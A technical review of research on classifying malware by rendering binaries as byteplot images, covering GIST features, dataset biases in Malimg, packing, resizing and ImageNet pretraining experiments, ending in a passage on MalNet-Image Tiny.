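*A Signal Processing Approach To Malware Analysis* (Nataraj, 2015) reports 97.4% accuracy on Malimg when each file is assigned the family of its nearest neighbor in GIST features. Malimg has 9,342 files by that paper's count. GIST's filters resemble the Gabor filters that networks learn from photographs, so this result gives some support to the idea that such filters suit byteplots.

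GIST also records where texture appears in the image. Swapping the top and bottom halves of a byteplot would leave its texture almost unchanged, but the averages would move to different squares of the grid. Nataraj compared GIST with two other descriptors. One averages filter responses over the whole image, so it records texture without position. The other records the brightness of large blocks, so it captures layout but hardly any texture. GIST was more accurate than either. It is also a larger descriptor (320 numbers, against 96 and 17), but the result suggests that the position of a pattern matters as well as its appearance.

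The makeup of Malimg also makes high accuracy easier to reach. In 2019, Beppler, Botacin and colleagues pointed out in *L(a)ying in (Test)Bed* that two of Malimg's 25 families are variants of one worm, Allaple. Allaple.A has 2,949 files and Allaple.L has 1,591, together 48.6% of the collection. The smallest family, Skintrim.N, has 80. A classifier that recognised every Allaple file and got half of the others wrong would still score 74%. Mislabelling all 260 files of the two Swizzor families, which look very similar, would lower accuracy by less than three percentage points.

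Microsoft's antivirus software gave a single name, Lolyda.AA, to a group of files in which Nataraj saw three distinct kinds of image. He proposed splitting the group by kind, and Malimg contains Lolyda.AA 1, 2 and 3 as separate families. The 520 files in these three families are poor evidence that malware families look different, since they seem to have been separated by how their images look.

### Where the patterns come from

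A Windows program consists of several sections, and different kinds of content produce different patterns. Zero padding is black. English text forms a fairly even band of dark to medium grey, because its characters have byte values between 32 and 126. Machine code has an irregular grain in which certain values recur. Tables of fixed-length records form stripes, and an uncompressed icon can appear as a slanted or repeated picture. Compressed and encrypted data look like television static.

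Images of one malware family look alike mainly because the files share most of their bytes. According to UCSB Vision Research Lab's *Signal Processing for Malware Analysis*, the project page for Malimg, most new malware is a modification of existing malware, so variants have "almost the same content". Nataraj gives the example of two variants of the program Regin, both 13,284 bytes long, that differ in seven bytes.

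Nataraj also measured how close such variants are in GIST's 320 numbers, using ten Windows families with ten files each. For each file, he calculated the distance to the nearest file in the same family and to the nearest file in any other. The median distance ranged from 0 to 0.08 within families and from 0.16 to 0.43 to other families. A median of zero means that at least half of the files in that family had the same GIST values as another file in it. With files this close to others in their family, nearest-neighbour matching classified every file correctly.

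Files with the same family name do not always produce similar images. In a larger experiment with 100 families, Nataraj got low accuracy on a family called Orsam!rts, whose images look nothing like each other. Some of its 56 files came from Microsoft's C++ compiler, others from Delphi or Visual Basic, and several had been processed by various packers (programs that compress or encrypt other programs). He suspects that the antivirus software had grouped unrelated files under one name. The compiler and the packer can therefore affect an image more than the family does.

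### Row width, inserted bytes and resizing

Row width determines whether a table forms vertical or slanted stripes. Suppose a long table has 16-byte records, each a byte of 255 followed by 15 zeros. At a width of 256, the white pixels line up in vertical stripes. At a width of 250, a row holds 15 records and the first ten bytes of the next. The other six bytes start the following row, so its white pixels shift six columns to the right and the stripes slant. A filter for vertical edges would respond strongly to the first image and more weakly to the second.

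The usual rule sets the image's width by file size, so a small difference in size can change the image a lot. If a family's files contain a table of 20-byte records, the table appears as stripes. These move four columns to the right with each row in a 99 kB variant, which gets a width of 256, but four columns to the left in a 101 kB variant, which gets a width of 384. The UCSB lab acknowledges "some arbitrariness in choosing the column width".

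Inserting one byte has little effect on texture. If the byte goes in front of the table of 16-byte records in an image 256 pixels wide, every later byte moves one column to the right, and the last byte of each row wraps round to the next. The stripes keep their angle and spacing but shift sideways by one pixel. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, every white pixel of the table would be in the wrong place, but GIST's averages would barely change.

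Windows programs usually pad each section to a multiple of 512 bytes, so a small insertion often uses up some padding and leaves later sections in place. A large insertion pushes everything after it down the image and into other squares of GIST's grid. Beppler and colleagues mention redundant data and moved sections as weaknesses of GIST for this reason.

Resizing removes the finest patterns. Nataraj shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels before computing GIST. Files of more than 1,000 kB have rows of 1,024 pixels, so averaging turns each group of 16 columns into one. In the example, each new pixel then covers exactly one record and has a value of 255 / 16, or about 16, so the stripes become an even dark grey. In a smaller file with rows of 256 pixels, averaging combines only four columns, and the stripes survive because every fourth pixel has a value of about 64 while the rest stay black.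 For large files, the "texture" that GIST measures is therefore the arrangement of fairly big blocks of bytes.

### A collection with thousands of families

Beppler and colleagues tested whether texture analysis works on malware found in practice. They used 19,979 files, collected by a security response team since 2007, from 5,715 families. They paired two descriptors, GIST and LBP (which compares each pixel with its eight neighbours), with eight standard classifiers, and also tested a ResNet without a descriptor. GIST with nearest-neighbour matching was usually the best of the descriptor methods. The table gives the better of its results at two image sizes.

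| Files | Families | GIST with nearest neighbour | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg, complete | 25 | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Malimg, without similar families | fewer than 25 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Response team's files, complete | 5,715 | 35.1% | not tested |
| Families with at least 50 files | 37 | 49.1% | 45.5% |
| 100 files from each of the ten largest families | 10 | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Eight largest families | 8 | 88.8% | 84.8% |

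Beppler and colleagues reproduced the high published accuracies on Malimg but got much lower ones on their own collection. Even with eight families, fewer than a third of Malimg's number, accuracy was about nine points lower. They attribute this to selection bias, since published collections contain few families, and those families tend to look distinct. Some researchers also leave out families that resemble one another, and doing so in this replication raised accuracy to 100%. Beppler and colleagues conclude that texture analysis may be impractical for real malware.

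The 35% figure overstates the problem. With 19,979 files in 5,715 families, the average family has three or four files. Many families must have just one, and if that file is in the test set, the classifier has no training examples of the family and can't name it. The 49% result for 37 families is more informative. The largest family supplies 18% of the files, so 49% is well above guessing but far from useful.

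Some of the errors may also come from the labels. The largest family, Delf, is named after the Delphi programming language, and antivirus companies use such names for programs that have little in common except the language. The experiment did not include a method that doesn't use images, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the labels and how much from the byteplots. It still shows that accuracy on Malimg is a poor guide to accuracy on malware families in general.

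### Packed programs

A packed program contains a compressed or encrypted version of the original and a short piece of code, the stub, that restores it when the program runs. Until then, most of its bytes look nearly random. According to Nataraj, going through the same packer does not make two families look the same. To test this, he ran 100 files from ten families through eight packers and treated each combination of family and packer as a new family. Matching by GIST put 99.4% of the 900 files, packed and unpacked, in the right one of 90 groups.

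Beppler and colleagues got the opposite result when they applied UPX, a common packer, to the files from their eight largest families. Of 32 combinations of descriptor, image size and classifier, 31 scored exactly 12.99%, because each assigned every file to the same family. The ResNet scored 12.5%, which is what guessing would give. Such uniform failure is easier to explain if the classifiers were trained on unpacked files, because nearest-neighbour matching trained on packed files could have picked up even slight similarities among them.

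In the Delft University of Technology bachelor thesis *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rietveldt (2026) tested networks on packed files after training them on either packed or unpacked ones. Each was an 18-layer ResNet, trained from a random start on 12 classes of malware and two of harmless software. Rietveldt scored them by macro-F1, which balances missed files against false alarms in each class and averages the results across classes, with 1 being perfect. A network trained and tested on UPX-packed files scored 0.95. Networks trained on unpacked files scored at most 0.15 on files packed with UPX or two other packers that rearrange the whole program. Packing can thus preserve similarity among files from the same packer while destroying their similarity to the unpacked originals.

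How much of a program a packer leaves unchanged matters more than the type of packer. In Rietveldt's files, zip and zlib compressed only the code section, and networks trained on these files scored at least 0.998. *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision* (Cardeira, 2026), another Delft bachelor thesis, describes zip and zlib files with the entire program compressed. Accuracy on those byteplots fell to between 50% and 55%.

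Cardeira's thesis also reports serious problems with this collection, which other Delft students used. The files are synthetic, and their sizes differ so much between classes that a simple classifier given only the file size identified every unpacked program correctly. Cardeira also compared files with a hashing method that gives similar files similar codes. Every unpacked file had a near-duplicate in a different part of the data, so each network was trained on near-duplicates of its test files. Perfect scores on the unpacked files are therefore weak evidence about what a byteplot contains.

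### Shrinking, blurring and turning the image

If fine texture carried the family signal, shrinking the images far enough should destroy it. Mitu (2026) tested this in *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?*, also a bachelor thesis from Delft, using 10,010 unpacked files that appear to be the same ones. Mitu trained a separate 18-layer ResNet from random initial weights for each of 13 image sizes and three resizing methods. Nearest-neighbour resizing (unrelated to the classifier of that name) keeps one original pixel for each new one, while bilinear and bicubic resizing blend neighbouring pixels.

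All the networks were more than 99% accurate on images as small as 8 by 8 pixels. At that size, one pixel stands for about 300 bytes of a 20 kB program, so stripes and grain have disappeared. On smaller images, accuracy depended on the resizing method. The last column shows results for a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixel values, on images resized with the nearest-neighbour method.

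| Image size | Network, nearest-neighbour | Network, bilinear | Network, bicubic | Decision tree, nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 83.2% |
| 2 × 2 | 94.0% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| 1 × 1 | 21.8% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 51.8% |

With 14 equally large classes, guessing would be right 7% of the time. Four bytes from fixed relative positions in a file were enough for 94% accuracy, and the decision tree classified about half the files correctly from a single byte. A single byte has no texture, but nearly identical files tend to have the same byte in the same place, so a few bytes can identify them. Given the duplicates that Cardeira found, this probably explains much of the accuracy.

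Mitu also blurred the test images without retraining the networks. Even a slight blur cut accuracy on the 8 by 8 images to 90%, and strong blurs brought most networks close to chance. Mitu then shrank images, enlarged them back to 224 by 224 pixels and tested the network trained at full size on them. When the resizing blended pixels, accuracy was close to chance once the images had been shrunk to 48 by 48. With nearest-neighbour resizing, it was still about 40%.

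Mitu concludes that broad texture alone is not sufficient and that coarse layout, sampled byte values and local contrast carry the family information. The blurring tests support only the narrower claim that a network trained on sharp images depends on sharp detail, which may only mean that blurred images are unfamiliar to it. They don't show that classification requires such detail, since networks trained on 8 by 8 images managed without it. The files seem to contain several cues that are each enough to identify the family, and a network learns whichever ones its training images contain.

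Layout is one of those cues. In another Delft bachelor thesis, *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations*, Tanasescu (2026) rotated and flipped byteplots from a 14-class collection. Even small rotations severely reduced accuracy. The effect of a flip depended strongly on its direction, which Tanasescu attributes to the vertical order of the sections. Flipping an image doesn't change the amount or fineness of its texture, so the networks must also have relied on direction or position. Training on a mixture with 25% distorted images restored much of the accuracy, so this reliance is partly a result of how the networks were trained, as with blur.

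### Headers, code and data

Researchers often use heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that seem to influence a network's answer, to find the features that identify a family. Cardeira cites earlier research in which the decisive regions were often fixed structures such as the file header, the block at the start of a Windows program that lists its sections. Rietveldt describes a study by Brosolo and others of networks that classify UPX-packed malware. Its heatmaps suggest that these networks rely less on the scrambled sections at the top of the image and more on the overlay, which is data attached after the program's last section that UPX leaves unscrambled.

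The Delft experiments found little dependence on headers. Cardeira blacked out the top 32 of 224 pixel rows, which in a 20 kB file hold roughly the first 2,900 bytes, more than a typical header. The network's accuracy on byteplots fell by at most four points for any packer. Rietveldt covered just the header with random noise, and macro-F1 stayed at 1.00. Headers could still matter more in other collections, because a network trained on many near-copies can lose one cue and have plenty of others.

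Rietveldt also covered the code and data sections one at a time, and compared the loss in performance with the loss from adding noise of the same size at a random location. The table shows the resulting macro-F1 scores. In the encrypted files, a simple cipher with a random key had scrambled only the code section.

| | Code covered | Random area of that size | Data covered | Random area of that size |
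|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked files | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Code encrypted with a random key | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Code compressed (zip and zlib) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Covering the code of an unpacked program lowered the score, but less than covering a random area of the same size, which would often have included some of the data. Once encryption turned the code into noise, the networks stopped depending on it and relied more on the data section. Yet the heatmaps still marked the compressed code as important, even though replacing it with random noise did not change the score. Heatmaps alone, including those in the earlier research on headers and overlays, are therefore weak evidence of which parts of a malware file a network uses.

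### Texture, layout and shared bytes

One of Cardeira's comparisons comes close to separating texture from layout. Cardeira drew each file both as a byteplot and as a 256 by 256 pixel grid in which the brightness at row i and column j shows how often byte value i is followed by byte value j. The grid records local patterns but not where in the file they occur. On unpacked files, classification was perfectly accurate with either kind of image, and also with file size alone.

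The more useful comparison uses programs packed with MPRESS, which shrank most of them to similar sizes and left no near-duplicates. File size alone gave 52.5% accuracy, while the network trained on byte pairs reached 37.1% and the one trained on byteplots reached 96.5%. Blacking out the bottom 32 rows, where MPRESS puts its stub, lowered the byteplot network's accuracy by 15 points. The byteplots evidently contained family information that the byte pairs did not, likely about position.

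The evidence is limited because it comes from only 520 files in eight classes. A 25 kB file also has too few byte pairs to fill a grid of 65,536 pixels, so the byte-pair images may have been too sparse to learn from. A simple classifier reached 86.5% without any image, using the file size and a few measures of how random the bytes are.

Files in a malware family share long runs of bytes in roughly the same order, so their images have similar texture and layout, and the files are often similar in size. "Texture" therefore describes only part of what they have in common, and the 2011 paper's phrase, "in layout and texture", is more accurate than the shortened version that later authors took from it. When the files of a family do not share their bytes, as in Orsam!rts and probably much of Beppler and colleagues' collection, their images do not look alike.

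Shared bytes also weaken the case that byteplots resemble photographs. GIST's success shows that filters suited to photographs can detect the similarity between variants, but almost any consistent summary would give similar results for two files that differ in seven bytes. Nataraj found that random projections also preserve the similarity, though they use no rows, filters or texture. A random projection treats the file as one long list of numbers and computes many randomly weighted sums of them.

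## Pretrained and randomly initialised networks on small malware collections

In June 2026, Vhito and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks on Malimg, once from ImageNet weights and once from a random start. Pretraining did not raise average accuracy, which was 93.84% for the pretrained networks and 93.99% for the randomly initialised ones. But it cut the average training time from 858 seconds to 401.

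| Network | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, random start | Difference (points) | Time, pretrained | Time, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 95.88% | 94.77% | +1.11 | 629 s | 946 s |
| ResNet50 | 95.45% | 95.56% | −0.11 | 317 s | 1,336 s |
| EfficientNetB0 | 91.49% | 94.03% | −2.54 | 347 s | 659 s |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.55% | 91.60% | +0.95 | 312 s | 490 s |
| Average | 93.84% | 93.99% | −0.15 | 401 s | 858 s |

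Accuracy rose for two networks and fell for two. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,892 images, so the gap between the averages corresponds to about three images. EfficientNetB0's drop in accuracy corresponds to 48 images. The choice of test files would not easily explain a drop that large, but a second run from different random weights might have given a different result.

Vhito and colleagues correctly describe the difference in accuracy as not statistically significant, but four pairs of networks can't show that pretraining has no effect. Treating the four differences as a sample gives a 95% confidence interval for the average effect that runs from a loss of about 2.8 points to a gain of about 2.5. This range is wide compared with the differences between published methods for Malimg, which are often less than one point.

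The evidence for faster training is better, because all four networks trained faster from ImageNet weights. But more than half of the total time saved comes from ResNet50, and without it the speedup drops from a factor of 2.14 to 1.6. The times also depend on the stopping rule, which ended training once a network had gone five epochs (passes through the training images) without improving.

He and colleagues found the same pattern on COCO with 35,000 photographs or more, but Malimg looked small enough for pretraining to raise final accuracy too. The usual reason to expect this, given in *Malware Classification Using Deep Boosted Learning* (2021), is that good initial weights keep a network with many parameters from overfitting when labelled data are scarce. A network may need less data to learn Malimg because so many of its files are close variants of one another.

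All eight networks in the comparison of starting weights scored below 96%, which is low for Malimg, since matching GIST features gives more than 97%. In a separate experiment by Vhito and colleagues, on images of 64 by 64 pixels, an EfficientNetB0 reached 99.13% and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) reached 97.81%. The eight networks therefore probably fell well short of what they could achieve, and they may rank differently when trained well.

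Image size may be part of the problem. Vhito and colleagues describe their Malimg images as 32 by 32 pixels. Each of the four networks divides the width and height of its input by 32 before the final averaging, so it would reduce such an image to a single position. Shrinking a file to 1,024 pixels also removes most of its fine texture. If the networks received the images at that size, the experiment hardly tests whether photographic texture filters suit byteplots.

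### App permissions and API calls drawn as images

Vhito and colleagues repeated the comparison on two collections that don't consist of byteplots. One has 15,036 Android apps, each represented by the permissions it requests, such as access to the camera. The other has records of API calls, which are a program's requests to Windows, for instance to open a file. They describe both tasks as having two classes, harmless and malicious. Drawing such data as an image puts unrelated items next to each other. Two permissions become neighbouring pixels only because they are close together in a list or because a row break happens to place one below the other.

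| Network | Permissions, pretrained | Permissions, random start | API calls, pretrained | API calls, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 69.29% | 36.99% | 69.65% | 44.28% |
| ResNet50 | 67.19% | 67.19% | 61.19% | 40.80% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 68.36% | 66.07% | 72.64% | 26.37% |
| MobileNetV2 | 62.75% | 63.01% | 18.41% | 30.85% |

On API calls, pretraining helped three of the four networks, by 20 to 46 points. Yet the paper concludes that it has "negligible or negative benefit" there, because accuracy was low for every network. It attributes the low accuracy to drawings of API calls being unlike the natural images that ImageNet features suit. Low accuracy is a good argument against drawing API calls as images, but it doesn't show whether pretrained or random starting weights are better.

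The table doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, because many of the networks seem not to have learned the task. Of the 15,036 apps, 63.0% are harmless and 37.0% are malicious, so a network that gave every app the same label would score about 63.0% or 37.0%. The randomly initialised MobileNetV2 scored 63.01% and the randomly initialised DenseNet121 scored 36.99%, so the first most likely labelled every app harmless and the second most likely labelled every app malicious.

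DenseNet121's 32-point gain from pretraining is the main evidence for the paper's claim that ImageNet features help with permissions. But the randomly initialised network labelled every sample malicious, and if it had labelled every sample harmless instead, the gain would have been six points. The pretrained MobileNetV2 scored 62.75%, slightly worse than labelling every sample harmless.

ResNet50's two scores are also suspicious because they are identical, at 67.19%. Two networks with different starting weights can get the same number of apps right by chance, but this is unlikely in a test set of this kind, and the table gives no training time for either run. Giving every app the same label wouldn't explain the match either, because 67.19% is neither class's share. The same result may have been entered twice, or the same trained network tested twice.

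The API scores are even stranger, with five of the eight below 50%. They are consistent with a test set of only 201 samples, on which guessing would usually score between 43% and 57% if the two classes were equally common. The pretrained MobileNetV2 scored 18.41%, so reversing all its answers would give 81.59%, the best result in the table.

A score of 26% could come from a good network if the software swapped the two labels between training and testing, or from a useless one that nearly always named the rarer class. It could also come from a mediocre network on a harder task with more than two classes. The full collection contains eight malware families as well as harmless programs, and guessing among nine equally common classes would score 11%.

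A common technical fault could also explain some of the failures. All four designs use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using statistics from the current batch of images during training, but running averages of those statistics during testing. If a randomly initialised network stops training early, the averages may not yet match its weights, and it can fail on test images after doing well on training images. Pretrained networks start with averages that match their weights. If this fault caused the failures, pretraining helped by preventing it, which has nothing to do with texture.

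In the same paper, boosted decision trees working directly on API sequences distinguished each of the eight families from harmless programs with an average accuracy of 97.46%, so the data don't seem to be the obstacle. A useful comparison of starting weights would first need a randomly initialised network that clearly outperforms always predicting the same class.

### Earlier comparisons

In 2018, Chen compared a pretrained Inception network with a smaller, randomly initialised one on Malimg, the Microsoft contest files and a collection of 27,157 harmless and malicious programs. Chen trained only the last layer of the pretrained network.

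| Method | Image size | Malimg | Microsoft | Harmless or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Inception | 224 × 224 | 99.25% | 98.13% | 99.67% |
| Boosted trees | 224 × 224, compressed to 80–100 numbers | 98.44% | 96.01% | 98.16% |
| Small Inception, random start | 28 × 28 | 95.28% | 94.57% | 98.42% |
| Boosted trees | 28 × 28 | 95.37% | 90.15% | 94.92% |

Image size could explain most of the pretrained network's lead on Malimg and all of it on the other two collections. Larger images raised the boosted trees' accuracy by 5.9 points on the Microsoft files and 3.2 on the third collection, while the pretrained network led the small Inception by only 3.6 and 1.3 points. A network may not benefit from larger images as much as trees do, but Chen's results cannot separate the effect of image size from that of pretraining.

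The frozen features beat the boosted trees on large images, and the gap is wider when all families count equally. On the Microsoft files, the pretrained network correctly identified 96.63% of each family's files on average, compared with 85.80% for the trees. This comparison is better evidence that ImageNet features are useful than the one with the small Inception, because both methods started from images of the same size. It does not show that ImageNet features are more useful than those a large network could learn from the malware itself.

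In a preliminary experiment, Chen also combined pretrained and randomly initialised networks in a weighted mix, which raised accuracy by 0.3% and cut the false positive rate by a factor of 4.2. The two networks probably made different mistakes, although combining networks often helps even when they have the same kind of starting weights.

Hikmat Farhat and Veronica Rammouz looked mainly at training time in *Malware Classification Using Transfer Learning*. They divided the 10,868 Microsoft files into 9,000 for training and 1,868 for testing, and used four pretrained networks: VGG16, ResNet50, ResNet152 and MobileNet. For the first 15 epochs they trained only two new layers on top of the frozen network. They then unfroze everything and trained for ten more epochs at a very low learning rate, so that the pretrained weights would change only slightly.

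All four networks passed 94% accuracy on the test files after one epoch. The comparison network, which closely resembles VGG16 but started from random weights, needed more than 75 epochs to match what the pretrained VGG16 reached in 25. The pretrained network may have trained more than three times as fast, because an epoch takes less computation when most layers are frozen.

Some of that saving may reflect the settings, because Farhat and Rammouz used the same untuned settings for the randomly initialised network as for the pretrained ones. Their main learning rate of 0.01 is high for the Adam optimiser, whose usual default is 0.001. A high rate matters little when only two new layers are being trained, but it can slow or destabilise a deep network trained entirely from random weights. Even so, the randomly initialised network eventually caught up, as such networks did on COCO.

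Prajapati and Stamp (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of Image-Based Learning Techniques for Malware Classification*, used a larger and harder collection of 26,413 images from 20 families. They froze most of the pretrained VGG-19 and ResNet152, and the two networks reached 92.16% and 91.50%. Their best image network without pretraining scored 89.55%, but it had only two convolutional layers. VGG-19's 2.6-point lead over it could come from depth as easily as from pretraining.

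They also flattened each image into a single row of pixels and trained a network whose filters covered only consecutive values. It scored 89.32%, almost the same as the small two-dimensional network. The two networks also differed in image size and filter settings, but the result gives no sign that patterns spanning several rows helped much. This matters for the texture argument because a two-dimensional texture filter from ImageNet could detect such patterns and a one-dimensional filter could not.

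### How many layers to freeze

If ImageNet filters suited byteplots, freezing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. Mitsuhashi and Shinagawa (2020), in *High-Accuracy Malware Classification with a Malware-Optimized Deep Learning Model*, tested how much of a pretrained network to freeze on Malimg. They began by freezing the first 80% of the convolutional layers in each of six networks. They trained on a reduced collection with 80 images per family so that the largest families would not dominate.

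All six networks learned the training images, but only VGG16 and VGG19 improved on images held back for validation. The other four, including ResNet50 and DenseNet201, had much higher accuracy on ImageNet than the two VGG networks, so accuracy on photographs did not predict success on malware under these settings. Mitsuhashi and Shinagawa acknowledge that different settings might have helped the other four.

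They then froze 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the layers in the two VGG networks and raised the limit to 240 or 320 images per family. The best result was 99.72%, which both networks reached with the 320-image limit, VGG19 with 60% of its layers frozen and VGG16 with 40%. With the 240-image limit, their results fell to 99.65% and 99.68% respectively. The difference between 99.65% and 99.72% is about seven of Malimg's 9,339 images, too few to establish an ideal share of frozen layers.

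The accuracies are also hard to interpret because Mitsuhashi and Shinagawa scored the networks on all 9,339 images, apparently including those used for training. With a limit of 320, the reduced collection has 4,699 images, and 90% of these were for training, so the networks would already have seen about 4,230 of the images they were scored on.

The overlap is worst for the small families. In 19 of the 25 families, every image fits under the limit, so only about 280 of their 2,779 images would have been new to the network. More than three-quarters of all the new images come from the two Allaple families. An accuracy of 99.72% means 26 errors, and if all of them were among the roughly 280 new images from small families, the error rate there would be about 9%.

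The same researchers returned to the question in *Deriving optimal deep learning models for image-based malware classification* (2022), this time using cross-validation, in which each file is classified by a network that did not train on it. Their best accuracy was 98.96% on Malimg, equivalent to about 97 errors in the full collection, and 91.03% on Drebin, a collection of Android malware. The highest accuracies tended to come from recent network designs with relatively few frozen weights. The researchers suggest starting with about half the weights frozen and gradually reducing that share.

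Filters learned from photographs therefore seem to need some adjustment for malware images. The freezing experiments don't show whether these filters are a better starting point than random weights, because even a network with nothing frozen begins from ImageNet weights. Mitsuhashi and Shinagawa would have had to train the same architectures from random weights to find out.

Only Vhito and colleagues ran a true random-start control, and they ran each configuration once.

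| Study | Malware collection | Comparison without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vhito and colleagues | Malimg, app permissions, API calls | Same four networks from a random start |
| *Malware Classification Using Transfer Learning* | Microsoft | Near-copy of one of the four pretrained networks |
| Chen | Malimg, Microsoft, harmless or malicious | Smaller network on smaller images |
| Prajapati and Stamp | 20 families | Network with two convolutional layers |
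| Mitsuhashi and Shinagawa | Malimg | None |

### Why Malimg is a weak test

Even a perfect control would reveal little on Malimg, because scores are already close to 100%. *Malware Classification from Binary Images Using Machine Learning* (2026), a review of 69 studies, gives a highest accuracy of 99.97%, equivalent to about three errors in the whole collection, from a combination of several pretrained networks. Much smaller systems come close, with MalShuffleNet (2.5 million parameters) reaching 99.03% and a system built on MobileNetV2 reaching 99.82%.

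When accuracy is close to 100%, a real advantage changes the results for very few images. If pretraining halves a network's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the network makes about five errors instead of nine on a test set of 934 files, a tenth of Malimg. Two runs of the same network could easily differ by that much.

Mitsuhashi and Shinagawa point out that the GIST method confused C2Lop.P with C2Lop.gen!g and Swizzor.gen!I with Swizzor.gen!E. The names in each pair mean nearly the same thing, and the four families contain 606 files. A classifier that labelled every other file correctly and guessed at random within each pair would score 96.8%. Differences above that level could therefore mostly reflect how well a network separates two pairs of very similar programs.

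The test is easier still because related files appear in both the training and test sets. Cardeira cites earlier studies which found that near-identical files dominate collections such as Malimg, so a network can succeed by recognising near-copies of its training files. A random split makes this likely. With 80% of the files used for training, a test file from Allaple.A has about 2,360 relatives in the training set. A stricter split would keep each group of near-duplicates in one set, or put older malware in the training set and newer malware in the test set.

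Near-duplicates would tend to make the scores of pretrained and randomly initialised networks more alike, because both kinds of network can memorise the training files and recognise their close relatives. An ordinary split of Malimg could therefore hide any benefit of pretraining for recognising new variants that share less code with known ones.

Methods without learned filters also do about as well as many networks. In Chen's experiments, principal component analysis reduced each large image to 100 weighted sums of its pixels, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Classifying each file by its five nearest neighbours on those numbers gave 97.90% accuracy, and a random forest gave 98.12%. The frozen Inception network beat the best of these methods by 0.8 percentage points, or about eight files in a test set of some 950.

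Equal scores on Malimg, or a lead of a point or less for the pretrained network, are therefore weak evidence about whether pretraining helps. Abouelkhaire, Yousef and Traoré (2026), in *Image-Based Malware Type Classification on MalNet-Image Tiny*, tested ImageNet pretraining in a controlled experiment on a larger collection, with 43 types of Android malware.

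## What pretraining adds on MalNet-Image Tiny

MalNet-Image contains 1,262,024 byteplots of Android apps, about 135 times as many images as Malimg. Freitas, Duggal and Chau (*MalNet*, 2021) built it from AndroZoo, a research archive of apps. They labelled each app with software that reconciles the names given by up to 70 antivirus programs. Every image is labelled with a type, such as worm or spyware, and a family of related programs within that type. There are 47 types, counting harmless apps as one, and 696 families.

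An Android app keeps its compiled code in a DEX file, which consists of a header, a list of identifiers and class definitions, and a data section. Freitas and colleagues drew this file as a byteplot and scaled each image to 256 by 256 pixels. They also made a colour version that gives each of the three parts its own colour channel, so colour marks the part and brightness gives the byte's value. The colour filters of an ImageNet network could respond to these colours. However, when Freitas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on colour images, it did no better than one trained on grey ones.

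MalNet-Image Tiny is a smaller version of MalNet-Image for quick experiments. It excludes the four largest types (adware, trojans, riskware and harmless apps), which leaves 87,430 images of 43 types. These have a fixed split of 61,201 images for training, 8,743 for validation and 17,486 for testing, so researchers who use it can compare their scores directly.

Files of one family usually share most of their bytes, but a type can cover dozens of families that share much less. The Spr type in the Tiny subset, for example, covers 46 families. To sort files by type, a network must either find something a type's families have in common or learn each family separately.

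### Macro-F1 and the rarest types

Adware makes up 70% of the full collection, so a program that called every app adware would be 70% accurate. Its macro-F1 would be below 0.02. For each type, F1 combines precision P (the share of files given that label that really belong to the type) with recall R (the share of the type's files that the network finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The program would score 0.82 on adware and 0 on the other 46 types, and macro-F1 is the plain average of all 47.

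The Tiny subset is less imbalanced, but its types still range from about 17,000 images to 113. Fourteen types have fewer than 300 images each. Together they account for 3% of the images but a third of the weight in the score.

Macro-F1 weights every type equally, so a single rare type can change it by 0.01 or 0.02. On the full collection, Freitas and colleagues raised a ResNet-18's macro-F1 on types from 0.467 to 0.488 by giving mistakes on rare types more weight during training. The F1 of the smallest type, Click, rose from 0 to 0.91. Averaged over 47 types, that gain adds 0.019, which is almost the whole improvement. Click's score depends on only about 23 test images.

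### Fifteen runs of one network

Abouelkhaire and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the Tiny subset 15 times with different combinations of settings. One run repeated the published method and scored 0.6510, matching the 0.651 that Freitas and colleagues reported. Most of the others used a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) that works without a planned learning-rate schedule.

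The team also tested two kinds of augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a mixture of 70% worm and 30% spyware is labeled "0.7 worm, 0.3 spyware". TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen change to each image, such as a rotation or a shift.

Some runs included a feature pyramid, which combines feature maps from several depths of the network so that it can recognise a pattern at different sizes. Scaling every file to 256 by 256 pixels makes the same block of code look larger in a small file than in a big one, and the pyramid was meant to compensate for this.

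The table gives the 11 runs that used the newer optimiser and weighted all types equally in training.

| Run | Starting weights | Augmentation | Feature pyramid | Image | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Random | None | No | Grey | 0.6317 |
| 4 | Random | None | No | Grey | 0.6449 |
| 6 | Random | None | No | Grey | 0.6535 |
| 8 | ImageNet | None | Yes | Colour | 0.6654 |
| 9 | ImageNet | None | No | Grey | 0.6656 |
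| 10 | ImageNet | Mixup | No | Colour | 0.6698 |
| 11 | ImageNet | Mixup | No | Grey | 0.6728 |
| 12 | Random | Both | Yes | Colour | 0.6755 |
| 13 | ImageNet | TrivialAugment | No | Colour | 0.6764 |
| 14 | ImageNet | Both | No | Colour | 0.6927 |
| 15 | ImageNet | Both | Yes | Colour | 0.6927 |

Judging by the listed settings, two pairs of runs differ only in their starting weights. Without augmentation, pretraining raised macro-F1 by 1.2 points, from 0.6535 (run 6) to 0.6656 (run 9). With both kinds of augmentation and the feature pyramid, it raised macro-F1 by 1.7 points, from 0.6755 (run 12) to 0.6927 (run 15). Nearly all the improvement was in recall, which rose by 2.1 points in the first pair and 2.5 in the second, while precision rose by 0.2 points or less.

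These comparisons are better controlled than most on Malimg because the network, the images and the split stay the same. The scores are also far enough below 1 to leave room for improvement. The team chose which version of each network to test based on its score on the validation images, not the test images.

### Is a gain of one or two points real?

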